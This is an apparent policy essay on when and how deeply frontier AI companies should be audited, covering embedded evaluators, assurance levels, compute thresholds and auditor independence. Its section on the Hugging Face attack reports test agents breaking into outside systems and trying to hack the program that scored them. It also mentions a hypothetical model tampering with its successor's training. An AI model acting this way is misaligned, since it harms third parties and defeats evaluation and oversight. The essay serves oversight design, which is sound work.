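After an incident, an outside auditor can ask how the company failed and whether it could fail that way again. Routine audits often lack such a definite question. Brundage and colleagues want a fresh review after serious incidents. They observe that in many industries rigorous outside scrutiny began only after a major disaster, and they hope AI can avoid repeating this.

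An auditor who arrives after an incident can examine only what somebody recorded. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A law that uses incidents to trigger audits therefore also needs a separate duty to log what internal agents do, starting well before anything goes wrong.

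Auditing a company whenever it reports an incident could also discourage reporting, because it gives managers a reason to call the event a minor bug. Whistleblower protections and penalties for concealment would reduce that temptation, as would having evaluators already inside the company who could see the event for themselves.

### Evaluators who stay

Embedded evaluators gained support quickly in the autumn of 2026, partly because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, asked for them. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on the risks of its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand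 His Models*, Ball, 2026).

His second essay, dated 30 November by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, outlines a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the parts that bear on audits:

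- Developers would assess every frontier model when its training or internal use begins.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for risks involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security.
- Evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners work on site.
- A qualified agency could hold back a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

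Amodei had earlier considered limiting how much compute companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap on compute only slows the company down. The government could stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, which makes the quality of the testing much more important than under a disclosure law.

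Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan's provisions that let states go further than the federal law and leave compliant companies open to lawsuits. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, so he thinks a law that raised everyone to it would not be enough. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people but, Parekh notes, proposed no role for government in enforcing them.

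The evaluators have set out their own terms. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, researchers and heads of evaluation groups ask all frontier companies to accept five conditions:

- **Independence.** Frontier companies do not own or govern the evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
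- **Plurality.** Several organisations take part, and they may publish their disagreements with each other and with the company.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators keep their funding, and have some protection from lawsuits, when their conclusions are unflattering.
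- **Access.** They see what the company's own highly privileged staff see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The research group Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and its page *Governance* reports more than 200 signatories. The signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, and they also ask for more public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

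The letter's access condition is the most demanding. An Illinois auditor will be entitled to documents, but under the letter an evaluator could also use the company's internal tools and question staff privately. The redaction condition would also be a large change, because a company could delay publication only for a limited time.

Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that visits before release are not enough, because some of the worst risks arise much earlier, during internal use. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a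 model. Apollo has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument can be judged separately from that interest.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. If a developer claimed to monitor all its internal agents, an evaluator could look for an unmonitored one. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

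### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues give the most developed account of how deep an audit should go. They define auditing as checking a developer's claims and judging its practices against the relevant standards, both of which depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

The audit should cover the whole company, because a model's risk also depends on the hardware it runs on and the people who make decisions about it. Brundage and colleagues list four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and wider social effects such as addiction. An audit of all four would go beyond the catastrophic risks in American state laws.

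Their scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describes how much confidence an audit can justify. Cost and duration rise with the level.

| Level | Access and scope | Duration | What an outsider can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | A fixed period | The claims about that system hold up if the company's information is accurate | Yes, it is the best of current practice |
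| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and risks across the company | Longer | The company's practices, as well as the system, stand up to checking | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a fuller view of systems and processes | Longer still | Serious errors are less likely to have escaped the auditor | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct verification to detect a company that is trying to deceive | Continuous | The company is not hiding anything that would materially change the findings | No |

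For example, suppose a company reports using 9.6×10^25 training operations, just under the American threshold. At AAL-1, an auditor might recalculate the total from the parameters and training data the company has listed. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the reported figure with chip logs and interview the engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be confident that the logs were genuine and that no other run existed. The hardware needed to establish that is still years away.

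Brundage and colleagues would start every frontier developer at AAL-1 and have the few leading ones move up to AAL-2 soon. They count a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They chose capability over compute or spending because it is more directly related to risk. They focus on models whose weights are not public, since access and safeguards are quite different once anyone can download a model.

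Many of the paper's roughly fifty authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or plan to, which is a reason for some caution about their confidence in private auditing. The levels would still be useful to a sceptic, because a company that boasts of an "independent audit" would have to disclose which kind.

### Which trigger suits which level?

A trigger that fires often, on little evidence of danger, can justify only a light audit. One that fires rarely, after something alarming, can justify a deep one. On that reasoning, the triggers and levels would match up roughly like this:

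| Trigger | Suitable depth | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a compute threshold | AAL-1 | Check the compute total, the developer's tests and its main safety claims |
| A company is among the most advanced developers | AAL-2, repeated | Examine security, internal use and how the company makes safety decisions |
| An evaluation finds a dangerous ability | AAL-2, focused on that ability | Check whether the safeguards work and who can get around them |
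| A serious incident occurs | AAL-2, and AAL-3 once feasible | Establish what happened from evidence the company does not control |
| Evaluators are always present | AAL-2, as a step towards the higher levels | Notice changes that make earlier findings out of date |

Auditors should trust a company least after an incident, because it may face lawsuits and has a strong reason to present events favourably. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which would suit such an audit, are not yet available. For now, an auditor would have to compensate with preserved logs, private interviews and, if there is a victim outside the company, the victim's records.

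An audit by a continuously embedded evaluator can still be shallow. If the evaluator sees only a dashboard built by the company, the audit remains at AAL-1 however long it lasts. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. Even an evaluator with full access has to choose a claim, find evidence that could disprove it and report the result in a form that others can use.

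Lawmakers can also combine triggers, as Brundage and colleagues do with periodic assessments, reviews after major events and automated monitoring. Each finding would list its assumptions and expire when one of them stopped being true.

### Which trigger would have caught the Hugging Face attack?

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Ball's summary of Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program scoring their performance. Apollo says the incident happened well before the model reached its final version.

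An audit triggered by release would not have begun, because the attack happened before the model was released. A yearly audit of OpenAI might have been under way at the time or might have ended months before. A compute threshold could have triggered an audit earlier if the model had already passed it, but an auditor checking total training compute would have had no particular reason to look at how OpenAI isolated its tests.

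A more basic problem is that staged screening relies on tests to discover whether a model is dangerous, and in this case the danger arose during a test. A good evaluation might have revealed the agents' remarkable ability to break into computers and triggered an audit, but only after they had used that ability on a real company.

An incident trigger would have fired if the law counted the attack as an incident, but Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether the attack met California's current definition. The audit would have come too late for Hugging Face but could have helped prevent a similar attack, at OpenAI or elsewhere. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) describes a series of attacks that year on business and government websites by agents being tested for their hacking ability.

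Embedded evaluators would have had the best chance of preventing the attack, because they could have questioned the test environment before the agents entered it. But OpenAI's own staff were also there and did not prevent it. An evaluator who specialised in biology, or who had no power to delay the test, might have made no difference.

A narrower trigger could build on Amodei's proposal to require an assessment when internal use begins. A law could require an outside check before a company first runs agents with strong hacking abilities on a system that could reach the internet, whether for work or for testing. The auditor would only need to examine the containment, which might take days. This trigger would have prompted a check at the right moment, but only if the company had recognised beforehand that the agents might be that capable.

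### Objections to automatic triggers

The incident illustrates the most serious objection to automatic triggers, which is that the audit can come after the risky internal use. A developer could avoid this by arranging the audit when it plans a large run, since it has already estimated the compute by then. Before training, the auditor can inspect the security, the containment plans and the conditions under which the company has promised to stop, but has to return to test the model once it exists. One threshold crossing would therefore have to trigger at least two checks.

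Cost is a weaker objection to auditing the largest models than to auditing those just above the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a light audit costs $1 million. At the cost per operation of xAI's Grok 4, that would add about 1 percent to the price of a training run at 10^26 operations and 10 percent at 10^25. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make some of the work cheaper, though never free. A legislator who wanted a threshold of 10^25 could keep the cost down by requiring only AAL-1 at that level and reserving AAL-2 for the most advanced companies.

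An audit could also make people too confident. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in an older post that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe, although the evaluations still gave companies a reason to do better. The problem remains, since Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A customer who reads that a model "passed an audit" may not know that the auditor examined an earlier version.

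Assurance levels and expiry conditions are the best available reply, because they make an audit's limits part of its result. But they help only people who read them, so regulators could also bar companies from advertising an audit without stating its level and date.

Developers might also stop just short of the threshold, since avoiding an American audit trigger at 10^26 this way would barely weaken their models. By the usual scaling law, training with 1 percent less compute raises a model's loss by only about 0.05 percent, which no user would notice. Even training with half the threshold compute would raise it by only about 3.5 percent. Heim and Koessler argue that avoiding a compute threshold makes a model less capable, which is true for large reductions in compute, but the effect is negligible just below the threshold.

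The regulator could audit a random share of the models in the range below the threshold, so that stopping at 9.9×10^25 FLOP would no longer guarantee that a developer avoids an audit. A test based on company spending would also remove most of the benefit of reducing the compute used in a single training run.

Critics raise two concerns about regulatory capture. Some suspect that large companies support audits because smaller rivals cannot afford them, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation for supporting regulation. A high threshold or a test of company size would address much of this concern by exempting those rivals. The second concern is that officials and auditors may grow too close to the companies they oversee. An automatic trigger is safer than a discretionary one because it prevents a friendly official from waiving an audit, though a friendly auditor could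 still approve the model.

### Are there enough independent auditors?

The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. Sharing the 13 audits in the staged example would give them about one each, compared with five each if all 60 models went straight to audit. Some of the members do research or policy work that is quite different from examining a company's security and governance.

Most people who could audit frontier models work for the developers. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill with compulsory assessments, would draw engineers, cybersecurity researchers and eventually insurers into verification by requiring companies to buy it. This is a good argument against waiting for a mature profession before requiring audits, since few firms will train auditors whom nobody has to hire. But if the mandate starts too soon, companies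 could end up hiring whoever is available. Delaying the requirement until 2028, as Illinois does, is one compromise, and starting with the few most advanced companies would be another.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to auditors employed by governments, because they doubt that most governments could recruit enough specialists or keep up with the technology. Officials would set minimum standards, accredit the private firms and punish them for negligent audits.

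#### Money and access

Evaluators usually need a contract with the company they examine. Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators have described being careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Banning fees that depend on the result does not solve this, because a company can pay an evaluator the same fee for a harsh report and never hire it again.

Tech Policy Press published a plan for frontier companies to pay into a common fund for assessments, on the grounds that charitable money is unpredictable and too scarce. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own safety association, would make the first payment. Pooling would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer, but it would still depend on the industry. An evaluator would be more independent of both if the companies had to pay a levy and a public body chose the evaluator, as the state would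 under AB 1. The state would then need enough expertise to choose well.

Charitable money has its own problems. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes the forum's members as closely tied to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two. The chief executive of one organisation, for example, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. The forum's independence standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it:

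- It overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers.
- It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.
- It lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It cannot stop a company from using future access as a lever.

These are mostly weaknesses in the rules, not evidence that any evaluator has softened a finding. Some ties are also hard to avoid in such a small field. *Trust but Verify*, the November study by Ziosi and others, examines how California should check companies' claims. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published it, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. A permanent ban on former industry staff would exclude many of the people who understand how frontier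 models are built.

A waiting period is more realistic. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. Even a one-year wait would address the pending job offer, the most direct conflict Bak-Coleman lists.

#### What financial auditing learned

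Financial auditing is much older, and there too the audited company pays the auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and the scandal put Andersen out of business.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made lead partners give up a client after five years, and made members of the audit team wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. It also created a public board to inspect the audit firms. The evaluators' letter already includes a version of the ban on other business. Rotation would be harder to copy because there are so few qualified teams. It would also conflict with the purpose of embedded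 evaluators, who become more useful as they learn how a company works, though a state could rotate individual evaluators and keep the team in place.

American public companies must also announce within four business days that they have changed auditors, and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. No frontier AI law has an equivalent. An Illinois developer could replace an auditor after a critical report without having to explain why. Lawmakers could easily copy the rule. They could also make the dismissal of an auditor trigger a new audit, with the state choosing the next auditor.
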